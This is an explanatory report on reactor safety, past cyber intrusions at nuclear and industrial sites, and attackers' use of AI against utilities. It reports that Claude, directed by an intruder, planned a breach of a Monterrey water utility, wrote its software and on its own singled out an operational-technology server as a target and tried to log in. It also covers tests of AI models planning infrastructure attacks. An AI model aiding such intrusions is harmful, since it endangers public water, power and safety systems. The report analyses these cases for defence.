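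After an ordinary trip, the core can melt only if the normal cooling stops, the emergency cooling fails or runs out of water or power, and the crew doesn't restore either in time. The core can also melt if the reactor fails to trip, but it may not. In a pressurised-water reactor, hotter water slows fewer neutrons, so the power tends to fall as the reactor heats up. The operators can also try to trip the reactor by hand or add boron, which absorbs neutrons.

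Choi and colleagues compare plants by scoring how vulnerable each is to a given attack. They multiply together the digital share, from 0 to 1, of each system the attack must get through. One fully analogue safeguard therefore brings the score to zero, which reflects the fact that an intruder can't hack a mechanical valve. But the score understates the vulnerability of a plant whose only analogue safeguard is a printout that nobody reads, and overstates that of a fully digital plant whose systems are well separated. A score of zero also doesn't rule out a broken part or physical tampering by a worker.

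### When backups share a fault

Backups help less if one cause can disable them all. Suppose a plant has three identical pumps, any one of which can cool the core, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million. But if one failure in 20 comes from something that disables all three, such as the same bad part or the same wrong setting, they all fail about one time in 2,000, or about 500 times as often.

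In February 1983, the protection system at Salem, a plant in New Jersey, had a failure of this kind. The system sent a correct trip signal, but both of the circuit breakers that should have cut the current to the control rods stuck. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. Poor maintenance had affected both breakers. The NRC later required separate equipment in case a trip fails.

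Software can hide a shared fault for longer, because every copy contains the same mistake and none of them wears out. In 1994, a test at Turkey Point in Florida revealed a defect in the program that starts emergency equipment in the right order. During some of its self-tests, the program could ignore a real emergency signal. It ran on four devices, and the defect could have affected any or all of them. The defect had not yet interfered with the response to a real emergency.

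A differently built device or a switch wired directly to the pump would have helped, but a fifth copy of the same program wouldn't have. This is why a fully digital plant worries security specialists more than an older one with analogue protection, even if the digital equipment breaks down less often. An intruder who found a defect shared by every copy might be able to trigger it in all of them at once, and AI tools are increasingly good at finding defects. The intruder would still need access to the equipment and enough time for the fuel to overheat.

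Choi and colleagues rank some defences that don't depend on better security software. Rules for staff are probably the weakest, because people make mistakes. Mechanical limits and analogue backups can stop some commands from doing harm. For example, Choi and colleagues say a mechanical device that stops a motor when it spins too fast could have protected the Iranian uranium centrifuges that the Stuxnet program destroyed around 2009. The strongest defence may be to design the process so that physics prevents the dangerous outcome, although this is hard to do in an existing plant.

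### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. A bad command to a control system could cause the same sort of disturbance. The reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve stuck open when it should have closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

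Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators then reduced it sharply, because their instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, long after the trip had stopped the chain reaction. The containment kept almost all the radioactivity inside. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million, according to Horner, who blames equipment failures, design flaws and operator error.

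The automatic equipment had begun to respond correctly, but people misled by their instruments stopped it. The most useful lesson for the AI story is that an intruder who could falsify readings might do more harm than one who could only send commands. The main protection against false readings is a separate set of displays that doesn't share sensors or software with the control system.

At Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the crew was testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The operators had disabled some of the safety systems and withdrawn nearly all the control rods. The reactor's design added to the danger, because its power rose instead of falling when the cooling water boiled, and the tips of the control rods briefly added power as they entered the core. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power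 surged and the reactor burst within seconds. It had no containment structure, unlike most other power reactors, and it burned for about ten days. Several reactors of this type still run in Russia, with changes that make another surge much less likely.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011, three reactors were running when an earthquake cut off the outside power. All three shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded generators, batteries and electrical panels across the site. Only one of the 13 diesel generators could still supply power. It was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground, and its electricity helped save two other reactors. Fuel in the first of the running reactors began to melt within hours, and fuel in the other two began to melt over the next three days. Hydrogen from the overheated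 fuel exploded, and radioactivity escaped from the damaged containments.

No single barrier failed in the same way in all three accidents. The trip worked at Three Mile Island and Fukushima but made things worse at Chernobyl. A shared cause, the flood, disabled the backup power at Fukushima, but Three Mile Island never lost power. The table's release estimates come from UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, and are in petabecquerels (PBq). One PBq is a million billion radioactive decays per second.

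| Accident | Iodine-131 released | Caesium-137 released | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | about 0.0006 PBq | negligible | None known |
| Chernobyl | about 1,760 PBq | about 85 PBq | About 30 within months; later cancer deaths uncertain |
| Fukushima | 100–500 PBq | 6–20 PBq | None from acute radiation sickness; one worker's later cancer death officially linked to radiation |

Early deaths at Chernobyl included two from the explosion and 28 from radiation sickness. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the 600,000 people with the highest exposure. Estimates that cover more of Europe are higher. Researchers can't identify most of these deaths individually because cancer is so common.

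In Fukushima Prefecture, authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the strain of evacuation and displacement, although not all of these people had left home because of the reactors. The response to a release can therefore kill people, as can the radiation itself. About half of Three Mile Island's core melted, but the plant released millions of times less iodine than Chernobyl. A meltdown doesn't necessarily poison a city, because the containment can keep radioactive material inside.

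### Zaporizhzhia without outside power

Zaporizhzhia, a Russian-held plant on the front line in Ukraine, lost all outside power for about 15 hours on 8 November 2026. The line failed at 02:36 and came back at 17:41, according to Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear power company, as cited in Fakty's *Після блекауту на Запорізькій АЕС відновили електроживлення* (2026). *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026), from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, says only that the outage lasted more than 12 hours. Kyiv Independent's *Power to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant cut, restored, IAEA says* mentions another 15-hour outage, in June.

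Four diesel generators started automatically, and nobody reported damage to the fuel. The plant's Russian-run management said all the safety systems had worked and radiation was normal, according to Interfax's *Внешнее электроснабжение Запорожской АЭС восстановлено*.

Fukushima also lost outside power, but its backups failed and its fuel was much hotter. Zaporizhzhia has six reactors, each about as powerful as the 3,000 MW example, and none has generated electricity since 11 September 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026). Three years after shutdown, fuel gives off about 2 kilowatts per tonne, according to the European Nuclear Society's *residual heat*. At that rate, a core with 80 tonnes of fuel would produce about 160 kilowatts, roughly as much as 80 electric kettles. A day after a trip, the same core would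 have produced 14 MW, nearly 90 times as much. At 160 kilowatts, it would take about 18 hours to warm 250 tonnes of water by 10°C.

The plant lost outside power again on 25 November, and staff switched off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors to save diesel. They kept cooling pumps running only for the pools of used fuel at units 1 and 6. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that temperatures were rising but remained within normal limits, and that staff would have to restart the pumps from time to time. Switching off these pumps at a reactor that had just tripped could melt the fuel within hours.

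Zaporizhzhia still isn't safe. It had ten outside power lines before the war and now depends on one. The Insider reports that the IAEA knew of no new diesel deliveries between March and the end of October 2026. To save fuel, managers had set only four of the plant's 20 generators (19 according to World Nuclear News) to start automatically, and staff would have to start the rest. In late November the IAEA thought the plant had enough fuel to run two generators for more than ten days. But an earlier outage had lasted 18 days (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026), and one in autumn 2025 lasted almost a month (Infokava, *Russia proposes local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, 2026).

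The plant was still using its diesels on 1 December, when *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026) reported that Ukraine had not yet replied to the proposal. The slow heating gives both sides time to arrange the repairs and fuel deliveries that the plant still needs. At a running plant whose diesels failed, however, the crew might have only hours.

### How often cores are supposed to melt

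Regulators ask engineers to estimate a reactor's core-damage frequency, the chance per year that its fuel will overheat seriously. The engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. They then work through each combination of failures that could follow:

core-damage frequency = sum of (frequency of each starting event × chance that the safety systems then fail)

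In an invented example, if a plant loses outside power once every 25 years and its backups fail in 1 of every 5,000 such outages, this route contributes 1 in 125,000 to the yearly chance of a meltdown. Real studies add up many such routes and include shared failures like the one in the pump example.

The 1975 US government study that Guerra and Khlaaf criticised for its omissions put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1990 the NRC published a more detailed study of five American plants. Its estimates, which covered equipment failures and human errors but not fires or earthquakes, ranged from about 1 in 250,000 at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 1 in 3,000 at Zion in Illinois, where later changes reduced the risk. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark. If all 94 American reactors were at that level, the chance of core damage in at least one would be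 about 1% a year.

The historical record is somewhat worse than the benchmark. Five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The rate is very uncertain because there have been so few accidents, and the same tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. Operators and regulators have also made changes after each accident. But the record is a good reason to distrust estimates that leave out floods, earthquakes or other shared causes.

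These frequencies are a poor guide to the chance that a deliberate attack would succeed. In the formula, the starting event happens at random, but an attacker chooses the event and its timing. The chance that the backups fail comes from experience with ordinary faults, whereas an attacker may target the backups first, look for a defect they share, and try again after a failed attempt. There is no reliable record of attempts from which to calculate a rate, and a new AI model could change the number or skill of attackers faster than engineers could compile such a record.

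An attack doesn't always work, but a plant's calculated frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year doesn't mean that an attack on it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a meltdown. The list of combinations is still valuable because a pump needs power and water whether a fault or a person has turned it off. Security planners can use the list to find the equipment whose loss would matter most and protect it separately.

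### Reactors that cool themselves

Passive safety systems use gravity, natural circulation or stored pressure to cool a reactor, so they don't need large pumps or diesel generators. In the AP1000, an American design from Westinghouse, water flows into the core from tanks inside the containment. The water boils, the steam condenses on the containment's steel wall, and the water runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof wets the outside of the wall to carry the heat away. The design can cool the core for 72 hours without operators or outside power, after which the crew has to refill the roof tank.

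Westinghouse calculated a core-damage frequency for the AP1000 of about 1 in 2 million per year, far below the figures for older plants. This may be too optimistic, because nobody has enough experience to check such a small number, and like other such estimates it doesn't account for deliberate attacks. A more convincing advantage is that a passive plant has fewer machines to keep running, since it relies on valves that only have to open once instead of pumps that have to run for days. But the valves still need either the right signal or a loss of power to open them, so the electronics that control them need independence and diversity.

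Some smaller designs go further by limiting how much heat the fuel can build up. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut the power to a gas-cooled reactor's cooling system and used no emergency cooling. They did the same with its twin a few weeks later. Both had been producing 200 MW of heat, and both cooled down naturally, because their tall, narrow cores lose heat through the walls and their fuel can withstand very high temperatures. This is direct evidence that a reactor can survive the loss of its normal cooling without further help from a machine or a person. But each reactor produces much less power than a conventional one, which tends to make the electricity more expensive.

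Most existing reactors are not like this. Of the 94 in the United States, only the two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are AP1000s. An AI or a human intruder at Shidao Bay could still stop the plant or break equipment, but would have much more trouble melting the fuel. At an older plant, the outcome would depend mainly on whether the intruder could also reach the safety systems and how much time the crew had.

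## How intruders have reached nuclear plants and other industrial systems

Intruders have broken into computers at nuclear sites many times, but no publicly known cyberattack has melted a reactor's fuel or released radioactivity. By early 2020, Choi and colleagues at the University of Maryland had counted more than twenty cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990, some of them accidents. They thought only two attacks had seriously disrupted operations, and neither involved a working power reactor. One affected an American plant that was already out of service, and the other an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

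The list is probably incomplete. Chatham House points out that operators and governments often keep such incidents quiet to protect sensitive details or because they fear losing public trust.

### How a plant separates its networks

The NRC's guidance sorts a plant's computers into five security levels, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. Systems that the public can reach are on the outside, the company's office computers are further in, and the equipment that controls and protects the reactor is at the centre. Data can flow from the two innermost levels towards the offices, but the office computers can't send anything back.

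Nuclear plants separate their control systems from their office networks in two main ways. With an air gap, no cable or radio link joins the two, so anyone who wants data from the plant has to collect it in person. A one-way device lets managers see the reactor's temperature from their desks. It has a light source on the plant side and only a light detector on the office side, so a message from the office has no physical path into the plant. A firewall is weaker than either because it relies on software to decide which messages can pass. A wrong setting, or a cable run around the firewall, can let an intruder in.

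Even a plant that blocks every incoming message has to accept replacement parts, software updates and the laptops of the engineers who install them.

### Is the isolation complete?

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's lobbying group, says in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that critical safety and security systems have no direct access to the internet, and no indirect access because they aren't connected to the plants' internal networks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a slightly weaker claim in 2003, when it said its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or only able to send data, according to OODA Loop (2003).

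The NRC's wording is better. NEI also says that some plants use isolation devices instead of air gaps, and a device that sends data to an office computer is a connection, although a fairly safe one if data can only go one way. NEI claims that isolation protects key equipment from attacks from outside networks. For other attacks, it lists separate measures, such as limits on portable drives and extra screening for people who work on digital equipment.

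Many control engineers are sceptical of air gaps. In *Cybersecurity of nuclear reactors*, a column in the trade magazine Control Global, the safety engineer Paul Gruhn says that disconnecting a control system is often impractical, because companies want data from several sites and remote help from suppliers, and that all air gaps are easy to breach. Joe Weiss, an engineer who has criticised the industry's confidence for years, says in the same column that he has documented more than 900 cyber incidents in control systems. His count covers many industries and includes accidents, so it doesn't measure how often anyone gets into a reactor's controls, but it does show that control systems can be reached.

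The column's moderator, Béla Lipták, exaggerates when he writes that sophisticated worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) "travel through the air" to reach isolated machines. His main example, the Stuxnet worm, got into its target on a portable drive that someone had to plug in.

NEI and its critics could both be right, since a contractor's laptop can still infect a plant that has no link to the internet. *Cyber security in the nuclear industry* (Ayodeji, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) groups the possible routes into a plant's control systems into five types: network connections, controllers, sensor signals, people and the supply chain. One-way devices mainly protect against attacks through network connections.

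### Three intrusions at nuclear companies

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 servers around the world within ten minutes. It got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, though nobody had targeted the plant. The worm came in through a consultant's connection to the company's network, which bypassed a firewall that would have stopped it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003).

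The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. The display that summarises the reactor's safety readings was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's main monitoring computer was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working, as did an analogue backup that printed the safety readings.

The company had missed two chances to prevent this. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but the engineers in charge of the plant's computers didn't know about it. In February 2002 the NRC had also warned plants about outside connections that bypass their defences. The company's office IT staff handled the warning and never told the plant engineers about it.

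Davis-Besse had not run since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, as CBS News reported, so its fuel had been cooling for 11 months. Operators at a running plant would have had far less time to respond if something else had gone wrong while the displays were blank. A blank screen is less dangerous than a false reading, like the one that misled the crew at Three Mile Island, because operators can see that the screen is blank and look elsewhere for the information.

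In December 2014, intruders stole reactor blueprints, electrical diagrams and employees' personal details from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors. They published some of the material online and threatened destruction unless the company shut down three reactors by Christmas. The company kept the reactors running and nothing happened. The South Korean government said the intruders had not reached any control systems, and Chatham House thinks one of their aims was to make the public doubt that the plants were safe. The separation between the office and plant networks seems to have kept the intruders out of the plant network, though the public evidence for this comes mostly from statements by the government and the company.

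The intruders at India's Kudankulam plant in 2019 also got no further than the administrative network. According to NDTV, their program was built to spy and collect data, not to cause damage. The plant first responded to rumours of a breach by saying that an attack on its control systems was impossible. A day later, its parent company confirmed that it had found the program on an office computer. Both statements may have been true, but anyone who read only the first would have thought there had been no intrusion.

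These cases support the industry's claim about safety systems, but not the broader idea that nuclear plants are cut off from the outside world. At Davis-Besse, a worm from the internet reached the control room's displays. The owner later installed a firewall between the plant and office networks, and American plants have since isolated their systems more strictly.

### Attacks that reached machinery

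The best-known attack on isolated equipment was at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The Stuxnet malware took over the controls of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium, and destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 over six months. The control room's displays showed normal speeds throughout. The plant had no internet connection, so the attack had to cross an air gap. Natanz isn't a reactor, though, and a broken centrifuge has no decay heat that could melt it. Chatham House notes that Stuxnet is one of very few cyber operations to have caused physical damage, and that the United States and Israel are the alleged attackers.

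On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. The companies restored it within about six hours, largely by sending crews to switch the equipment back on by hand. In December 2016, a second attack disabled a substation near Kyiv and cut power equal to about a fifth of the city's demand for roughly an hour, until engineers restored it by hand. US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. In both attacks, the most important safeguard was that people could run the grid without its computers.

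An attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 is more worrying for reactors. The intruders put malicious software, now known as Triton, on the controllers of the plant's safety system, which does the same job as a reactor protection system. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, as designed, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. But the intruders also seem to have made a mistake, and with better software they might have left the plant running without its protection.

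The Triton attack showed that intruders can reach safety systems. The controllers were from the Triconex range, which Choi and colleagues list among the digital systems the NRC has reviewed and approved for safety functions at nuclear plants. The same attack wouldn't necessarily work at a nuclear plant, because the intruders at the Saudi plant could reach the safety controllers through its network, and American nuclear plants are supposed to block that path. But the attack is a good reason to check that they do, and to keep a backup that works differently.

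#### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and bitter cold, intruders attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The grid operator lost contact with the farms and couldn't control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the destructive program, and the heat stayed on.

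In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that intruders had also attacked a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. They had stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers didn't lose their heat. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had done it. In February, Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) had mistakenly reported that the attackers failed to affect the generation or distribution of energy.

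Even a well-investigated attack's public account can therefore omit the most serious physical effect for seven months. CERT Polska links the attackers to a group often called Berserk Bear, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blame Sandworm, according to *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*. Both groups have links to Russia, and US prosecutors blame the unit usually called Sandworm for the Ukrainian blackouts.

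### Rating an attack by its physical effect

Choi and colleagues want analysts to work out what an attack could do to the plant before they look at the computers. They think security staff tend to protect every digital device without knowing which ones matter for safety. Plant engineers worry about a damaged core but pay little attention to minor intrusions such as a stolen password, even though most serious attacks begin with one.

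Their vulnerability score, which multiplies together the digital share of each system in an attack's path, works like this for Davis-Besse. The worm passed through the consultant's computer, the firewall, the monitoring computer and the safety display. All four were fully digital, so each counts as 1. The analogue printout counts as 0:

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

The score fell from 1 to 0 because the worm couldn't affect the printout. The zero means only that this attack could not have left the operators without safety readings.

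Choi and colleagues then consider the consequences, using a scale from the IAEA:

| Level | What the attack could cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing outside the limits of normal operation |
| 2 | A disturbance that the designers expected, with no significant damage to safety equipment |
| 3 | An accident that the plant's safety systems can handle |
| 4 | An accident more severe than those the safety systems must handle, possibly with a damaged core |

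Davis-Besse probably belongs at level 1, because the reactor was already off and its control and protection systems kept working. The theft in South Korea would also be at level 1, although it frightened far more people. The method's main advantage is that it separates embarrassing intrusions from dangerous ones. But the same attack can belong at different levels depending on what is happening at the plant. If Slammer had blanked the displays of a running reactor during an unrelated emergency, the crew might have made the emergency worse. The scale also gives little weight to stolen blueprints, which could help someone plan a worse attack years later.

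### What the intruders needed

Most of the attacks that affected machinery, or came close, took months or years to prepare.

| Target | Preparation | Knowledge | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Several years | How the plant had arranged its centrifuges and their controls | A portable drive, probably by way of contractors |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | How operators switched the power on and off | Office staff |
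| Saudi petrochemical plant | Almost a year inside the company's network | How one model of safety controller worked | The company's own network |
| Large heating plant in Poland | About nine months, counting from the first known theft of data | Operational information stolen from the plant | Accounts with wide access |
| Davis-Besse | None | None | A consultant's connection |

Davis-Besse is the exception. A worm with no particular target and no code specific to nuclear power got into the plant in a day, but it could only clog the network. Getting in can be easy if someone has left a connection open, but to damage a machine, an intruder has to know which command would harm it, what would normally prevent that, and how to stop the operators from noticing. The Natanz attackers needed to know all of this for a single type of machine.

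Much of this knowledge applies only to a single site. Ayodeji and colleagues say that anyone assessing a plant's weaknesses has to consider its particular devices, how they connect and how its networks are arranged. An attacker has to consider the same things. Reactors are also hard to model, because temperature, control rods and the by-products of earlier fission together affect their power. Ayodeji and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that only a sophisticated attacker could cause a catastrophe. Governments blame other states for most of the cases above, which fits that conclusion.

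Suppliers can make an intrusion easier. A weakness in one company's controller may exist at every plant that bought it, so an intruder who has studied it can use that knowledge at more than one plant. Suppliers and contractors also have legitimate reasons to connect to a plant or bring equipment inside. An employee who wants to cause harm may already have access and knowledge, and isolating the plant's systems can't stop someone who works inside. NEI says American plants watch for this threat.

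These patterns come only from attacks that somebody discovered and made public. Preparation time is the requirement most likely to change, because AI can help attackers study unfamiliar equipment faster.

### What the US rule requires

The main American rule on cybersecurity at nuclear plants is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 2009. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the rule's text in the online code (eCFR), still required owners in July 2026 to provide "high assurance" that they had adequately protected their computers. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency planning, and any supporting equipment whose failure would harm them. Owners must be able to detect an attack, limit the damage and recover. The NRC approves each plant's security plan and inspects how the owner carries it out.

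The rule requires several layers of defence, but it doesn't require owners to disconnect anything from the internet. The isolation comes from the NRC's guidance and the plans that owners write to follow it. An owner could propose a different arrangement, but would have to persuade the NRC that it was good enough.

The industry has long thought the rule too broad. NEI says that owners have had to identify thousands of digital devices at each reactor, most of which have nothing to do with radiation, and that protecting them all takes attention away from the important ones. In 2014 it asked the NRC to narrow the rule, but the NRC refused (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021). Choi and colleagues similarly criticize security staff who protect everything equally. But the worm at Davis-Besse disabled two systems that operators would have relied on in an accident, even though neither formally counted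 as safety equipment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may loosen its security requirements. Its June proposal, *modernizing security requirements* (2026), would replace many detailed rules with general goals and let owners choose how to meet them. The proposal covers guards, drug tests and cybersecurity, among other things. The NRC expects it to save between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The public had until 27 July to comment.

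An alternative cybersecurity rule, section 73.110, exists for new reactors licensed under Part 53. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide, would open it to plants with older types of licence. Owners who choose it start with the harm an attack could do and work back to the computers involved, much as Choi and colleagues recommend. The rule requires "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance", though the NRC has said since 2016 that it treats the two as equivalent.

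The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says that the overall proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists, and that its real purpose is to save them money. The savings are large, but they don't show that the cybersecurity changes in particular would make plants less safe. Starting from physical harm could better protect the equipment that matters most, but it could also let an owner leave a device unprotected because nobody foresaw how an attacker might use it. Much will depend on how hard the NRC's inspectors question the owners' analyses.

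### Smaller reactors with more connections

In 2026 Fuming Jiang, who coordinates safety and security work at the IAEA, told NDTV that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants" and that the agency was helping countries prevent it. NDTV's report doesn't name any plant where an intruder reached the reactor's controls. The intrusion at Kudankulam is enough to make his statement true, so the statement isn't evidence that anyone has taken over a reactor.

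In the same article, NDTV warns that small modular reactors could be more vulnerable because they are more automated and some will allow remote operation. This is NDTV's own assessment, not a quotation from an IAEA official, but Chatham House shares the concern. It says owners often won't be able to use air gaps at such reactors because the people running them will be somewhere else. The reactors will also rely more than older plants on ordinary software, which attackers are more likely to know already. Some will be in countries with little experience of cybersecurity.

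Designers of new reactors can plan for intruders from the start, which the designers of most older plants never had to do. *Protecting Next-Gen Reactors* (Lusk, 2025) describes a US government programme that encourages engineers to do this, as well as Idaho National Laboratory's work on the risks from suppliers. Many small reactors will also hold less fuel and cool themselves without pumps. A remotely operated reactor of this kind could be much harder to melt down than an old plant, though it could also be easier to break into.

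A reactor run from another city might have nobody on site. In Ukraine, crews restored the power by hand, and at the smaller Polish plant the operators' quick response kept the heat on. A company planning to run a reactor remotely needs to work out who would respond and how long they would take to get there.

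## How attackers have used AI against power, water and banks

So far, AI has mostly saved attackers time and study. They still get into utilities through weak passwords, equipment left open to the internet, and unpatched flaws. No public evidence yet ties AI to serious damage at any plant. But saving time and study matters a great deal, because the people who attacked Natanz and the Saudi petrochemical plant spent months or years learning how a single site worked.

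### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official and civilian data. Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's working files. It then asked Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, to help study one victim, a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts found in more than 350 of the files.

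The attacker used two commercial AI products. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the software and revised it when something failed, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. One of Claude's programs was 17,000 lines long. It used only publicly known methods, but Dragos thinks AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the offices and the operational technology. The attacker had told it nothing about industrial equipment, but it worked out what the server was for, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. Its repeated attempts to log in all failed. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the operational technology.

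A person directed this attack, but they had not set out to attack the water system and didn't seem to know much about such systems. The AI suggested going after industrial equipment. Suggestions like this might lead more people to try to reach a plant's controls, including thieves who set out only to steal records.

Dragos says AI didn't give the attacker any new ability against industrial equipment. It also says it hasn't seen attackers use AI that can break into infrastructure and disrupt it on its own, and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. Dragos sells network monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in saying that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. Its remarks about hype are easier to believe because they don't serve that interest. Still, a login page stopped the attacker, and a weaker password might have let them through. They would then have needed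 to know what to do with the equipment behind it.

### Scripts for industrial controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts, or short programs, aimed at a common family of Siemens industrial controllers. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers were looking for poorly protected controllers reachable from the internet. They disguised the scripts, which could read and change data inside a controller, as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. Some controllers in the family perform safety functions.

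The agencies wrote that this was "not a theoretical risk", but they mostly described preparation. They thought the attackers were probably studying sites and testing scripts to disrupt equipment later. They did not name the attackers or report any physical damage. Their most important advice was to make the controllers unreachable from the internet, which American nuclear plants are already supposed to do.

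Siemens controllers also ran the centrifuges at Natanz, but the makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges themselves. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky thinks attackers still lack such knowledge. Kaspersky expects AI to supply it eventually, because industrial firms are asking public chatbots about their engineering problems. That depends partly on whether AI companies train their models on those conversations, and many business customers can opt out. But models can also learn a lot about pumps and turbines from textbooks and manuals.

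Hackers disrupted some utilities that summer. In some American towns they changed the water pressure, and officials told people to boil their water as a precaution (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*). A British power plant shut down for four days after an attack that The Telegraph attributed to Iran-backed hackers. Sabin reports that the type of controller in the agencies' warning played a key role in the attacks on water systems. This doesn't prove that AI-written scripts caused the disruption, because people can attack the same controllers without AI. Help Net Security reports that another group, which US agencies believe has links to Iran, had been attacking controllers in water systems and energy facilities since at least March without needing any software flaw.

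Specialists told Sabin that AI hadn't fundamentally changed how hackers get in. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to get hold of a device or work through its manuals before attacking it. An AI that has read the manuals can answer their questions.

#### The French supermarkets

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers interfered with the refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. Some units warmed to about 50°C, food spoiled and several shops reported fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* used the attack to introduce a prediction by Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit. He thinks AI-powered attacks could plausibly hit electricity, finance, water or the internet within a year, and he advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. The article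 says nobody has confirmed that AI was involved in the French attack.

Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it was not an AI attack. The supermarkets were using old equipment that no longer received updates and was connected directly to the internet with its default passwords, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The case is good evidence that a simple intrusion can cause physical damage at hundreds of sites in one night. The French hackers apparently didn't need AI, though it might help someone find other neglected machines faster.

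### Tests of what AI models can do

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published the results of nearly 17,000 tests in which it had ten AI models plan attacks. In most tests a model had to make a single decision, but in 2,520 it had to produce a complete plan. The figures come from Yeni Şafak and from *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

| Models | Attempts that produced a workable plan |
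|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Three other frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos gave the models information about their targets that real attackers would usually have to collect themselves. The models' plans sometimes left out essential steps or relied on access the models didn't have. Frenos also ran the tests in simulation, so a plan the testers judged workable may not work at a real plant. The results come from one round of tests and mostly concern planning, so they don't fully support the headline about AI "getting better at hacking".

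In other ways, the study may understate the danger. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the software guiding the models was fairly simple, and that a better version could have improved their scores. But Frenos makes its money from security, and outsiders can't easily check its results because it didn't name the models.

The best open-weight model's score may be more worrying than the 90% figure, because people can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor them or cut them off. The developer of a commercial model can do both, although this didn't stop the attacker in Monterrey from using Claude.

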